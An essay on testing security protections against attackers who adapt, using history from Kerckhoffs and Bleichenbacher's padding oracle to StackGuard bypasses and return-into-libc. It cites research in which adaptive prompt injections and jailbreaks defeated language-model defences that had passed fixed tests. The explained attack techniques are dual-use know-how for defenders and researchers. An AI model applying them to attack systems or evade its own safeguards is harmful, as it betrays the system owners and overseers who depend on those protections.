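# Lessons from computer security for testing new protections against attackers who adapt

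## Why stopping known exploits does not show that a protection is secure

A protection is any measure meant to stop attacks on a computer system, such as a check inside a program, a filter in front of a server, or extra training that teaches an AI model to refuse certain requests. Anyone who proposes a new protection has to show that it works. The easiest way is to collect attacks that succeeded in the past, run them against the protected system and count how many still succeed. Designers of protections for ordinary software, image classifiers and language models have all published results of this kind. In all three fields, other researchers then bypassed protections that had passed such tests, often with variants of known attacks.

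### A document viewer with a guard

*Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014) lists PDF viewers, browsers, office suites and operating systems among the everyday programs written in C and C++. These languages leave it to the programmer to check that data fits the space reserved for it. Suppose a PDF viewer reserves 64 bytes of memory for a document's title and copies in the title from the file without checking its length. A title longer than 64 bytes will overwrite whatever comes next in memory. The missing check is a vulnerability, which is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its designers meant to prevent.

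An exploit is a concrete input or program that uses a vulnerability to reach an attacker's goal. In this example, the exploit is a PDF file with an overlong title. Somewhere past the title in memory is a saved address that determines where the viewer continues after it finishes copying. The attacker picks the last bytes of the title to replace this address with one of their choice, and the viewer continues from there.

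Adding the length check would fix this bug. But Szekeres and colleagues point out that such bugs are hard to find and take manual work to fix, and they thought it unrealistic to rewrite billions of lines of C and C++ in safer languages. So engineers also build mitigations, which are protections meant to make a vulnerability unusable without removing it. Suppose the viewer's maker adds a guard that keeps a second copy of the saved address elsewhere, compares the two copies before the program uses either, and shuts the program down if they differ.

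Whether the guard works depends on who is attacking. A threat model defines what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and what resources the attacker has. In a threat model for the viewer, the attacker might want to run programs on the reader's computer, be able to send the reader any file, have no other access to the machine, and have a month to practise on a private copy of the viewer. The attacker would also know exactly how the guard works, a convention that cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing protections for machine-learning models, explains that designers should write down a threat model because without one, a claim that a protection works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, a burglar who sits down at the reader's keyboard has in a sense got past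 the guard, but this doesn't refute the maker's claim, which covers only attackers who have no access to the machine beyond sending files.

### Three ways to test the guard

The maker now gathers 300 malicious files that attackers had used against the unguarded viewer and opens each one in the guarded version. Each file overwrites the saved address, so the two copies differ and the viewer shuts down. This is a static test, which runs a fixed set of attacks written without regard to the protection under test.

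A more demanding tester keeps the technique of using an overlong title but reworks the exploit. A variable that records whether the document may start other programs happens to lie between the title and the saved address. A title long enough to change that variable but too short to reach the address lets the document start other programs. The two copies of the address still match, so the guard does nothing. Szekeres and colleagues illustrate this old trick with a variable named isAdmin, which a program checks before performing privileged operations.

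The tester can also invent a new attack, perhaps one aimed at the protection itself, by finding where the program keeps its second copy and a way to alter both copies at once. Reworked exploits and new ones are both adaptive attacks, meaning attacks within the threat model that someone designed or tuned with knowledge of the protection.

A new protection should at least be tested against reworked versions of known techniques, because these take an attacker little effort. The technique is already public, so the attacker only has to learn what the protection detects and avoid it. Carlini and Wagner (2014), in *ROP is Still Dangerous*, took four real exploits that the designers of one protection had shown it to stop. Once they had an exploit running on their own machine, they needed less than half a day to get it past the protection. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves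 Second*, bypassed 12 protections for language models, most of which had originally been reported to have near-zero attack success. They adapted existing ideas to each protection, and they stress that they did not need a fundamentally new attack.

Resistance to new kinds of attack is harder to use as a pass mark than resistance to known exploits. Testers cannot invent attacks on schedule, and a tester who fails to invent one has learned little about the protection. Still, new ideas do appear, and they can invalidate a whole line of thinking. Herley and van Oorschot (2017), in *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit*, give the example of a once common assumption that an attacker who cannot insert malicious code into a program cannot make it behave maliciously. Researchers disproved this by showing how to string together fragments of the program's own code.

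### One success proves insecurity, but failures do not prove security

The guard is secure if every attack that the threat model permits fails, so a single file that takes over the viewer proves that it is insecure. The static test covered 300 of the permitted attacks. The number of possible one-megabyte files alone has about 2.4 million digits, because each of the million bytes can take 256 values. Testing can prove security when a tester can try every possible attack, such as all 10,000 four-digit PINs, but this is almost never possible. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the designer has to show that no attack works.

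A claim that a system will avoid harm covers an indefinite future, and Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that no period of use without incident can confirm it. Herley reports using a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not show that the password is secure, but it also does not refute the claim that longer passwords are necessary for security. Herley's main argument is about such claims of necessity. To refute "every viewer without this guard is insecure", one would have to find a secure viewer that lacks the guard, and nobody can observe that a viewer is secure. People can therefore always cite new attacks as a reason to add a protection, but no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary.

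"This guard is sufficient" is a better sort of claim, because one successful attack refutes it. Herley and van Oorschot recall the standard advice from the philosophy of science, which is to put the effort into refuting a claim and not into confirming it. The maker who opens 300 old files in a viewer built to stop those files is doing close to the opposite. The same two authors compare the situation with the old problem of induction, in which no number of white swans rules out a black one. Swans at least do not change colour after reading the survey. Bridge-builders have it easier too, since nature does not respond to better bridges with new types of storm. (Herley and van Oorschot do not conclude that security is beyond scientific method. Biologists also study systems that have to survive adversaries.)

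Unlike testing, a mathematical proof can rule out a whole class of attacks at once. However, it covers only attacks within its mathematical model, and the real system can differ from that model. Herley and van Oorschot describe a variant of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that researchers had proved secure. Others then attacked it by observing how real implementations reported errors, a detail that the model had left out.

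### Why the known exploits look alike

The 300 files are a biased sample as well as a small one, so collecting more of the same kind would not fix the problem. Attackers wrote them before the viewer had a guard, when overwriting the saved address was the easiest way to reach their goal and carried no penalty, so they all did it. The guard detects this shared feature, but attackers lose their reason to use it once the guard ships.

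This selection effect also occurs outside PDF viewers. Carlini and colleagues describe it for programs that automatically search for inputs that fool an image classifier. People have tuned all the existing programs against existing protections, so there is a good chance that they will work badly against a new protection, whatever its merits. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in research on jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to give help it was trained to refuse. Designers commonly test a protection on a fixed set of prompts that worked against some earlier model when the prompts were published.

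Testing on known exploits is also often somewhat circular, because the designer has usually studied the same exploits while building the protection. Carlini and Wagner propose a remedy that requires no testing. If a protection detects one particular feature of an attack, its designer should have to argue that the attack cannot work without that feature. The viewer's maker would have to argue that nobody can exploit an overlong title without changing the saved address. Checking what else is stored between the title and that address would quickly have shown that this argument fails.

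*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) surveys signals that owners add to images and other visual material to protect them. The owner fixes the signal at release and cannot revise it afterwards, while anyone who wants to remove it can work from the released material. According to the survey, a signal's robustness against uninformed adversaries is therefore little evidence of its robustness against informed ones. The survey grades the evidence for each method partly by whether anyone who knew about the protection has tried to defeat it.

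### What 300 failures are worth in numbers

Suppose each attempt succeeds independently with the same unknown probability p. The chance of seeing no success in 300 attempts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the largest value that gives this outcome at least a 5% chance. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n after n attempts without a success, which here is 3/300 = 1%.

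If a protection blocks all 300 malicious files in a test, its maker can say with 95% confidence that the attack success rate is below about 1%. The attack success rate here is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the goal. The exact formula appears in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on small medical trials, and it assumes independent patients who all run the same risk. Malicious files are seldom independent, because attackers copy from one another. If the 300 files are minor variations on 12 originals, and the variations on each original all succeed or all fail, the test is closer to 12 trials, and the same formula gives an upper bound of about 22%.

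Testers can also miscount successful attacks. A tester who records a success only when the saved address changes would score the reworked exploit as a failure. For a similar reason, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked whenever a study reports "no events".

Even with 300 independent files, the bound holds only for further files from the same source. At a true rate of 1%, someone who sends another 300 files from that source still has a 95% chance that at least one works. The attacker in the threat model does not draw files from that source. They read about the guard, practise on a private copy, discard the files that fail and send the one that works. The static test estimates an average over a collection, whereas the security claim is about the worst case over everything in A. Carlini and colleagues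 give the example of a system that fails on one input in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an adversary who understands the system can go directly to the failing input.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed attacks with attacks that adapt. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, so that the model follows them against its user's wishes. The experimenters first tested several protections on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, against fixed injection templates from a benchmark. They then used procedures that revised the injection after each attempt, based on the outcome. The revised injections succeeded up to 50% of the time against protections that had stopped most of the templates. Most security evaluations of AI agents,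 which are language models that can take actions such as sending email, still use a fixed attack strategy, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026).

### What static tests are good for

A static test is still worth running, and worth running first, because it can show in an afternoon that a protection fails to stop last year's exploits and is therefore insecure. The usual cause may be a simple mistake, such as a guard that is off in one version of the viewer or compares only half of the address. Running the same 300 files again after every change to the program will also reveal whether a programmer has accidentally broken the guard. The tester should also run the files through the unguarded viewer, where they ought to succeed, because a broken exploit fails in the same way as one stopped by a working guard. Carlini and colleagues warn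 that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how the tester applied them.

Some real attackers never adapt. Herley notes that adapting usually takes effort, and a criminal who mails an old exploit to a million addresses may not bother to rework it for one unusual viewer. A protection can therefore do some good while few people use it, and a company deciding whether to switch on a cheap one this month could reasonably care whether it stops the mass mailing. But stopping such attackers is weak evidence that the protection is secure. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the protection, and regard stopping one as an "absolute bare-minimum".

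Fixed samples are most reliable for testing harmless inputs, because people who write ordinary PDF files will not change their habits in response to the guard. If the maker opens 300 ordinary documents, picked at random from those that customers really use, and the viewer never shuts down, the rule of three applies, and the guard probably interrupts fewer than one such document in a hundred. This kind of test measures the false positive rate, the share of legitimate behaviour that a protection wrongly flags. According to the survey of AI agents, most published evaluations leave this rate out, even though a protection that stops 95% of attacks is impractical if it also flags 40% of legitimate behaviour.

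## Ciphers and penetration teams, 1883 to the 1990s

### The enemy knows the system

Cryptographers had to plan for attackers who adapt long before anyone wrote software. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist August Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* translates one of them as saying that the system should "not demand secrecy" and may fall into enemy hands "without inconvenience". Secrecy then depends only on the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents agree on beforehand and can change at any time. If the enemy learns the key, an army can choose another the same day, whereas replacing a secret method means inventing a new one and teaching it to every telegraph clerk.

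Claude Shannon gave the idea a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), which Diffie (2015) traces to a confidential report that Shannon wrote in 1945. Shannon treats a cipher as a family of transformations, one for each key, and assumes that the enemy knows the whole family and how likely each key is. The assumption is "pessimistic and hence safe", and in the long run also realistic, because an enemy will eventually find out which system is in use. The designer also loses little by making it. If the enemy doesn't know which of three ciphers is in use, the choice of cipher counts as part of the key and triples the number of keys, whereas one extra letter of key would multiply that number by 26.

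A large number of keys does not by itself make a cipher secure. Simple substitution, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another throughout a message, has 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Trying them all at a billion a second would take about 13 billion years, but that figure applies only to an attacker who tries keys one at a time. Newspaper readers solve these ciphers as puzzles, because English is so repetitive that most keys turn the ciphertext into gibberish. Shannon estimates the length at which only one sensible message remains as H(K)/D, where H(K) is the logarithm of the number of keys and D measures the redundancy of the language, about 0.7 decimal digits per letter for English. Shannon takes the logarithm of 26! to be about 20, which gives a length of about 30 letters. The correct logarithm is 26.6, which gives 38 letters.

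Shannon also defined a kind of security that holds against every attacker. A cipher has perfect secrecy if intercepting the ciphertext leaves the probability of each possible message unchanged. Suppose two people encrypt a single letter by moving it along the alphabet by a random number of places from 0 to 25. An enemy who intercepts a Q learns nothing, however much computing power they have, because each of the 26 letters had an equal chance of producing it. Perfect secrecy requires at least as many keys as possible messages, so the correspondents need a fresh key as long as everything they send. Almost everyone prefers a short key that they can reuse, and the most a designer can hope to show for that kind of cipher is that breaking it would take too much work.

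### What the attacker may ask for

The enemy in Shannon's model intercepts traffic and analyzes it. Real enemies often have more information, and cryptographers classify attacks by what the attacker can obtain. In a known-plaintext attack, the attacker has some messages together with their encrypted forms, perhaps because a weather station opens every report with the same words. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker chooses the messages. American codebreakers did something like this in 1942, when they suspected that "AF" in Japanese signals stood for Midway. They had the garrison there announce by radio that its water plant had broken down, and the Japanese then reported that AF was short of water. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt with a published key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt, so every attacker can freely encrypt chosen messages.

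A chosen-ciphertext attacker can also get things decrypted. This may sound like giving the game away, but a server on the internet decrypts whatever arrives and then reacts to it in some way. The attack is adaptive if the attacker can pick each ciphertext after seeing the answers to earlier ones. Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon gave the strong form of this definition in 1991. Cryptographers usually present it as a game between an attacker and a referee:

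1. The referee generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker submits ciphertexts one at a time. The referee decrypts each and returns the result, which the attacker can use in composing the next.
3. The attacker hands over two messages of equal length. The referee tosses a coin, encrypts one of them and returns the ciphertext, which is the target.
4. The attacker goes on submitting ciphertexts as before, but may not submit the target itself.
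5. The attacker guesses which of the two messages the target contains.

An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time, so the attacker's advantage is the distance between the probability of winning and 1/2. An encryption scheme is secure in this sense if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can get more than a negligible advantage. The definition limits what attackers can see and how much they can compute, but not which method they use, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

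RSA, the best-known public-key scheme, fails this test in its plain form. It turns a message m into the ciphertext c = mᵉ mod N, where N and e are public. With a toy key of N = 3233 and e = 17, the message 65 becomes 2790. The attacker may not submit 2790 for decryption, so he multiplies it by 2¹⁷, reduces the product modulo 3233 and submits the result, 3017. The referee treats 3017 as an unrelated number and returns its decryption, 130, which the attacker halves to get 65.

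### A million questions to a server

Daniel Bleichenbacher showed in 1998 that an attacker in this game needs only one bit of each answer from the decryption service. Before that, an engineer in the 1990s could dismiss the game as purely theoretical, because nobody runs a service that decrypts strangers' messages and sends back the contents.

Web servers at the time used RSA to receive the secret key for each encrypted session. Under a standard called PKCS #1, the sender first padded the secret to a fixed format: a zero byte, a byte with the value 2, at least eight random non-zero bytes, another zero byte and then the secret. The server decrypted the block and checked the format. Some servers sent back a recognisable error message when the check failed, so anyone could send them a ciphertext they had made and learn whether it decrypted to a block in the correct format.

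Suppose the attacker has recorded a ciphertext c that encrypts the padded block m. The attacker picks a number s and sends c·sᵉ mod N, which decrypts to m·s mod N, as in the toy example. If the server accepts, that number must begin with the bytes 0 and 2. For a 1024-bit key, it therefore lies between 2B and 3B, where B = 2¹⁰⁰⁸. So for some whole number r, m lies between (2B + rN)/s and (3B + rN)/s. Only one choice of s in tens of thousands passes the check, but each one that does confines m to a few narrow ranges. The attacker uses the remaining ranges to choose the next s, and stops when only one value of m is left. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack takes around a million queries.

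The attack breaks the scheme because each query depends on the server's previous answers. Nearly all of the million queries are malformed messages that the server correctly rejects. The attack does not find the private key or weaken the mathematical problem behind RSA.

The protocol's maintainers kept the padding and told programmers to hide the error by continuing with a random key whenever the format was wrong. This fix was hard to implement correctly. In 2017 Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found that variants of the attack still worked against 27 of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook's. The next version of the protocol, in 2018, dropped this use of RSA.

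### Tiger teams

Designers of operating systems met the same kind of attacker when computers began to serve many people at once. The US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share a machine, and in 1972 it asked a panel of experts how. The resulting report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) by the consultant James Anderson, estimates that secure sharing might cut the cost of running computers with classified data by 20 to 40 percent. Volume 2 (1972) says the problem looks "ridiculously simple" at first glance, since an operating system already has to protect its users from one another's buggy programs. But manufacturers had built those protections to stop programs that reached forbidden memory by accident, not malicious users who searched for a route the designers had missed.

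The usual test was to send in a tiger team (now called a red team), a group of experts who tried to break into the system on its owner's behalf. According to Anderson, no known tiger team had ever failed. Anderson still doubted the method's value, because the result depended heavily on who was on the team, and if a team did fail, the owner could conclude only that the system's security was unknown.

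Multics was the hardest target available. Its designers had made security a main goal from the start in 1965, and when the Air Force proposed to strengthen it further, the manufacturer, Honeywell, replied that it was already secure enough. Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, set out to show that it was not. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), they found Multics much better than its competitors but not secure enough for a machine open to users without clearance. They judged it adequate for a "benign" setting, in which everyone had clearance for at least secret material.

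In their commentary *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) describe how they worked. The Air Force bought time on the Multics machine at MIT, as any customer could, and they debugged their exploits on a duplicate system elsewhere before running them at MIT. They also planted a trap door (a concealed change that lets in anyone who knows about it) in the development copy of the system, which Honeywell then shipped to the Pentagon. The officers had disarmed the trap door, but changing one instruction would have made it dangerous. Their published report hinted at its existence, but nobody found it until about a year later, when it returned an odd error during a security audit at General Motors.

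Clark Weissman had meanwhile turned this kind of work into a procedure, the flaw hypothesis method. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, divides it into four stages. The team first studies the design and lists possible flaws. Sources include past flaws in similar systems, ambiguous passages in the design, and assumptions about the machine's state at startup. The team then ranks the possible flaws and checks them, mostly on paper and sometimes on the running system. For each confirmed flaw, it next asks what caused it and where else the same cause may have produced flaws. In one IBM operating system, a team traced a simple coding error to a shared piece of library code, through which the error had spread to many other places. Finally, the team recommends repairs, or outside precautions where a repair is impractical.

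This is an adaptive attack by definition, because the testers derive their hypotheses from the design of the system under test. Weissman quotes a team from the 1970s that used it to find more than twenty weaknesses in an IBM system in under ten person-hours. The team then kept confirming about one per person per hour, with the total limited only by the time available.

### Why fixing the holes was not enough

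The steady rate in that last example matters more than the total. If a team were running out of flaws to find, each new one should take longer. A team that still finds one an hour when its time runs out has probably seen a small part of the flaws, and fixing the ones it found will not make the next team's search much harder. *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes* (Saltzer, 1974) was the sixth edition of MIT's list of verified holes in Multics that nobody had yet fixed.

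Even a very thorough team misses some flaws. If a system has 50 flaws and a team has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest, it will miss five on average, and its chance of finding them all is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Weissman calls patching whatever attackers find "hack and patch" and considers it a losing strategy, because an attacker needs only one flaw while the vendor has to fix them all.

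Anderson's deeper objection concerns how the systems were built. Honeywell's GCOS III had a hardware check that confined each program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended. All 200,000 to 300,000 of its instructions therefore had to be right, and nobody could examine that many. The designers had no principle for deciding which parts needed a security check, so no one could say when the repairs were complete. Designers elsewhere kept making the same mistakes, and the National Bureau of Standards (1976) hoped its report on operating systems would make the same flaws recur less often from system to system.

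Anderson's panel recommended making all security decisions in one component, which it called a reference monitor. The monitor checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. Other programs must be unable to tamper with it, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Designers would begin with a mathematical model of the permitted accesses, prove that the model is secure, and then show at each step from model to finished code that the design still matches the model.

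Van Vleck recounts in *B2 Security Evaluation* that Schell's research for the Air Force led to explicit models of the government's rules for classified documents. In 1983 the Department of Defense published formal criteria for evaluating systems, known as the Orange Book after the color of their cover. The criteria graded systems up to class A1 and required more evidence at each step: documents, models and, at the top, a formal specification of the design. According to Karger and Schell, the improved Multics was the main example used to define class B2, and it received that rating in 1985.

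Classes B2 and above still required a penetration test, but its purpose had changed. Weissman's testers look for gaps in the argument connecting the security policy to the running code, so a flaw refutes something the vendor asserted in writing. Tiger teams had lacked such a definite claim to refute. Weissman accepts that such a test cannot show that a system has no flaws, but says it can put a "reasonable bound" on the knowledge and experience an attacker needs. That claim is more useful, though it holds only if the testers were at least as good as the attackers and had comparable time.

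### Proof and its assumptions

The planted trap door is the best argument for trusting only proof. Suppose a hidden piece of code opens the system to anyone who types a secret 64-bit number. A tester who tries a million numbers a second would need over 500,000 years to try them all, and ordinary use will never trigger the trap door. Karger and Schell call testing and friendly hacking "utterly useless" against this threat. Someone trying to prove that the code does only what its specification allows will find the trap door, because the proof can't be completed while it is there.

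For a long time, nobody could formally verify a full operating system in practice. The Air Force ended its funding for a provable version of Multics in 1976, and Schroeder, Clark and Saltzer, in *The Multics Kernel Design Project*, concluded only that verifiable kernels "may someday be feasible". In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a computer-checked proof for seL4, a small kernel with about 8,700 lines of C. The project took around 20 person-years.

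Proofs also rest on assumptions, which attackers can target. In his model, Anderson assumes that the system correctly identifies its users, that the hardware works and that nobody can walk into the machine room. Weissman adds that design documents often bury such assumptions, and that attacks will succeed if the real machine starts in a different state from the one the designers assumed. For example, some manufacturers shipped systems with training accounts for security officers still in place.

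The padding scheme meant to replace the one Bleichenbacher broke was OAEP, which Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway had published in 1994 with a proof of security against chosen-ciphertext attacks. In 2001 Victor Shoup found that the proof did not establish security against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks, and other cryptographers had to supply a separate argument for OAEP's use with RSA. The same year, James Manger showed that an attacker could still recover a message if the server revealed at which step decryption had failed. His attack needed about a thousand queries, far fewer than Bleichenbacher's. It would have worked even if the proof had been correct, because the proof assumed that attackers would not learn why a ciphertext was invalid.

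Almost every proof about public-key encryption is also conditional. It shows that anyone who wins the game could solve some mathematical problem, such as one about factoring large numbers. The evidence that the problem is hard is that many capable people have failed to solve it, so the proof still depends on failed attacks. Such proofs are progress because researchers can attack one short, public mathematical statement for decades, while a product changes with every release. But the statement that the problem is hard can turn out to be false.

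### SIKE

SIKE was a candidate in a contest that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran to find encryption that would withstand quantum computers. The method behind it dated from 2011, and SIKE itself had been open to public attack in the contest since 2017. It came with a proof that it was secure against adaptive chosen-ciphertext attacks if a certain problem about elliptic curves was hard. On 5 July 2022 NIST moved SIKE into a fourth round for further study. On 30 July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru posted an attack that recovered the secret key for SIKE's smallest recommended parameters in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

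A private key in SIKE is a secret map from one elliptic curve to another. Finding such a map from the two curves alone still appears to be hard. But SIKE's public key also had to reveal where the map sends two points, because the other party needs this to compute the shared secret. Castryck and Decru's attack combined this extra information with a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of geometry that few cryptographers followed. The attack showed that SIKE's security proof, though sound, relied on a false assumption. Christophe Petit had already shown in 2017 that the extra points helped an attacker against modified versions of the scheme, though not against the version in the contest.

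Eleven years of scrutiny had established that the methods familiar to people in the field did not break SIKE, but not how many relevant ideas lay outside the field. The attack that broke it relied on a theorem older than the scheme. The length of scrutiny is hard to interpret without some idea of who was looking and what they knew. SIKE was not an isolated case. Rainbow, another of the 15 schemes in the third round of the contest, also fell in 2022, when Ward Beullens recovered a key in a weekend on a laptop. In 2026 an AI model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a later signature standard.

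Open scrutiny did succeed in one respect, since the attack came before SIKE became a standard. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web connections in 2019, they also combined it with an established method, so an eavesdropper would have had to break both. Someone who recorded those connections and ran the new attack in 2022 still could not have read them.

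## Stack protections and intrusion detectors, 1996 to 2006

Protections for ordinary programs in the 1990s got much less scrutiny than SIKE, which spent five years open to public attack before anyone had to depend on it. One of them, StackGuard, was an ancestor of the protection now built into the GCC compiler. Crispin Cowan recalls in *StackGuard: A Historical Perspective* that one intern wrote the prototype in a few days. StackGuard's designers then tested it on whatever exploits they could find on the web and on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws.

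### Smashing the stack

The "saved address" in the PDF viewer example is called a return address. When one function calls another, the processor stores the address to come back to on the stack, a region of memory for temporary data. The called function then reserves stack space for its own variables, which often include a buffer, a fixed-size block for incoming data. On Intel processors the stack grows towards lower addresses, but a copied string fills memory towards higher ones, so a string too long for its buffer runs towards the return address.

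Suppose a function on a 32-bit machine has a 64-byte buffer. The next four bytes hold the saved frame pointer, which the calling function needs to find its own variables, and the four after that hold the return address. The classic attack goes like this:

1. The attacker sends 72 bytes. The first 64 contain machine instructions that start a command shell, the next four are filler, and the last four are the address of the buffer itself.
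2. The function copies all 72 bytes without checking the length, and so overwrites the frame pointer and the return address.
3. The function finishes, and the processor jumps to what it takes to be the return address, which now leads into the buffer.
4. The processor runs the attacker's instructions with all the privileges of the program.

Many of the programs attacked this way ran as root, the account with full control of a Unix machine. Attackers don't need the buffer's exact address, because they can fill the front of the buffer with instructions that do nothing. After a jump to any of these, the processor runs through the rest and reaches the attacker's code. In November 1996 the hacker magazine *Phrack* printed a tutorial on this technique by Elias Levy, under the name Aleph One. People had known about buffer overflows for decades, but according to Cowan, attacks became rampant only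 after the tutorial.

### The canary and its test

*StackGuard* (Cowan, Pu and colleagues, 1998) changed the compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Each compiled function puts an extra word, the canary, directly below the return address when it starts, and checks it just before returning. An overflow that reaches the return address has to overwrite the canary first. If the canary has changed, the program logs an attack and stops. The patch took under 100 lines, and programmers only had to recompile their programs.

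An attacker who knows the canary's value can write it back, and the prototype used the same value everywhere. The designers tried two remedies. One was to pick the canary at random each time the program starts. The other was a "terminator" canary, made of characters such as the zero byte, at which C's string functions stop copying. To keep copying past the canary, an attacker has to leave out the zero byte, which changes the canary.

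StackGuard's designers had thought about attackers who adapt, but their test was mostly static. They ran a published exploit against each of eight vulnerable programs, recompiled the programs with StackGuard, and ran the same exploits again. They say this simulates unknown attacks because StackGuard contained no information about the exploits. But it matters more that the people who wrote the exploits had known nothing about StackGuard.

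All eight exploits failed against the canary. In six cases the program halted as intended, but in the other two, SuperProbe and Perl, it halted "irregularly". The designers investigated and found that neither of these two exploits touched the return address. One overwrote a function pointer, a variable that holds the address of code to run later, and the other overwrote data outside the stack. They had failed only because the canaries had shifted other things in memory, and both produced a root shell once they were adjusted for the shift.

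The designers deserve credit for trying this and publishing the result. They also concede that just changing how the compiler arranges the stack stops most existing exploits, because these rely on exact positions. A change that shifted everything on the stack by a few bytes and checked nothing would therefore have done well on their test.

The day after StackGuard was publicly announced, Tim Newsham pointed out on Bugtraq that it might leave local variables unprotected. Steve Bellovin remembered an early version of Unix in which the login program kept its "logged in" flag right next to an input buffer. Cowan (1997), in *Re: StackGuard*, agreed that StackGuard protected only the return address, but said that it still stopped most of the past year's Bugtraq exploits that he had been able to obtain and try. The StackGuard paper is less careful, stating in its introduction that programs compiled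 with StackGuard "are safe from buffer overflow attack".

### Around the canary

StackGuard's designers stated the assumption it relies on, that the return address is intact if and only if the canary is intact. They reasoned that this holds because an overflow only lets an attacker write bytes in sequence. This argument is correct for a single overflow taken alone, and it is the kind that Carlini and Wagner later asked designers to give.

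Bulba and Kil3r (2000), in *Bypassing StackGuard and StackShield*, described how an attacker could replace the return address without changing the canary. The attack requires a pointer, a variable containing a memory address, just past the buffer. The program must also copy one piece of input into the buffer without checking its length, and later copy a second piece to the address in the pointer. The attacker overflows the buffer just far enough to change the pointer to the location of the return address. The second copy, which stays within its length limit, then writes directly over the return address. Not every program meets these conditions, but Bulba and Kil3r cite a bug in wu-ftpd, a widely used file server, as evidence that real programs can.

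Bulba and Kil3r told Cowan before publishing, and he proposed combining the canary with the return address using XOR, an operation on the bits of two numbers whose result changes if either number does. Changing the return address alone would then fail the check. He expected to have the new compiler ready by Monday. Bulba and Kil3r aimed the pointer somewhere else. A program keeps a list of functions to run when it exits and a table of addresses for the library functions it uses. An attacker who overwrites an entry in either one takes over the program without changing a return address, so no canary design would help.

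Richarte (2002), in *Four different tricks to bypass StackShield and StackGuard protection*, identified what the bypasses had in common. The program checks the canary only when a function ends, by which time it may already have used the corrupted data. The canary also guards only what lies beyond it, so variables between it and the buffer are exposed. Richarte regarded both problems as limits of the design. A third problem was a flaw in the implementation. StackGuard left the saved frame pointer on the unguarded side of the canary, so an attacker could change it and control where the calling function looks for its own variables. Richarte also found that the StackGuard release in use in 2002 offered only terminator canaries, so its users lacked the XOR version Cowan had made in response to the earlier attack.

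Later designs closed some of these gaps. Microsoft's compiler placed the canary where it also protected the frame pointer. ProPolice, from IBM, arranged each function's variables so that an overflowing buffer could reach only other buffers and the canary, and GCC eventually adopted it. A canary still doesn't stop an attacker who can write directly to the return address through a faulty array index, or who can read the canary's value first. But Szekeres and colleagues report that canaries typically add less than 1 percent to running time, so they are worth having anyway. Attackers had to do some work to move on to other regions of memory and other kinds of bug.

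### The non-executable stack

The classic attack also needs the processor to run instructions stored on the stack. Some months before StackGuard appeared, a programmer known as Solar Designer released a Linux patch that prevents this. In *2nd Linux kernel patch to remove stack exec*, Solar Designer (1997) reports checking that many existing exploits stopped working, except the author's own exploit for SuperProbe. Solar Designer also notes in this April message that attackers might get around the patch by putting their code somewhere other than the stack or by using suitable code already in the program.

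In June 1997, Solar Designer's *Non-executable stack patch* named the second idea return-into-libc and called it probably the best way past the patch, though he had not tried it. In August, his *Getting around non-executable stack (and fix)* included two working exploits. Libc is the standard C library, which nearly every Unix program loads. It contains a function called system(), which runs any command it receives, and the text "/bin/sh", the name of the command shell. The attacker overwrites the return address with the address of system() and puts the address of that text where system() will look for its argument. When the vulnerable function finishes, the processor "returns" into system() and starts a shell. The non-executable stack doesn't prevent this because all the instructions the processor runs come from libc.

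The August message came with a fix, a new patch that loaded libraries at addresses containing a zero byte so that a string copy would stop before the attacker could supply an argument. About five months later, Rafal Wojtczuk (1998) showed a way around it in *Defeating Solar Designer's Non-executable Stack Patch*. The patch had not moved the program's own code, which contains entry points for the library functions that the program uses. One of these is very often strcpy(), which copies strings. An attacker can return into strcpy(), have it copy instructions into a data area that the patch had left executable, and then run them.

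Solar Designer (1998), in *Re: Defeating Solar Designer non-executable stack patch*, called this a great idea and ended by answering yes to three questions: whether anyone can bypass the patch, whether there is still a reason to use it, and whether people who use it should still fix known overflows.

That is consistent with the case for the patch, which had always been that it made attacks take more effort. A return-into-libc exploit needs addresses that differ between versions of the library. An attacker attacking a server that restarts after each crash can try one version after another. But an attacker using a malicious web page may get only one try at each visitor, because a wrong guess crashes the browser and the visitor may never come back. Attackers later learned to chain many short fragments of existing code, a technique called return-oriented programming, which made them much less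 dependent on finding one convenient function.

### Sixteen unknown bits

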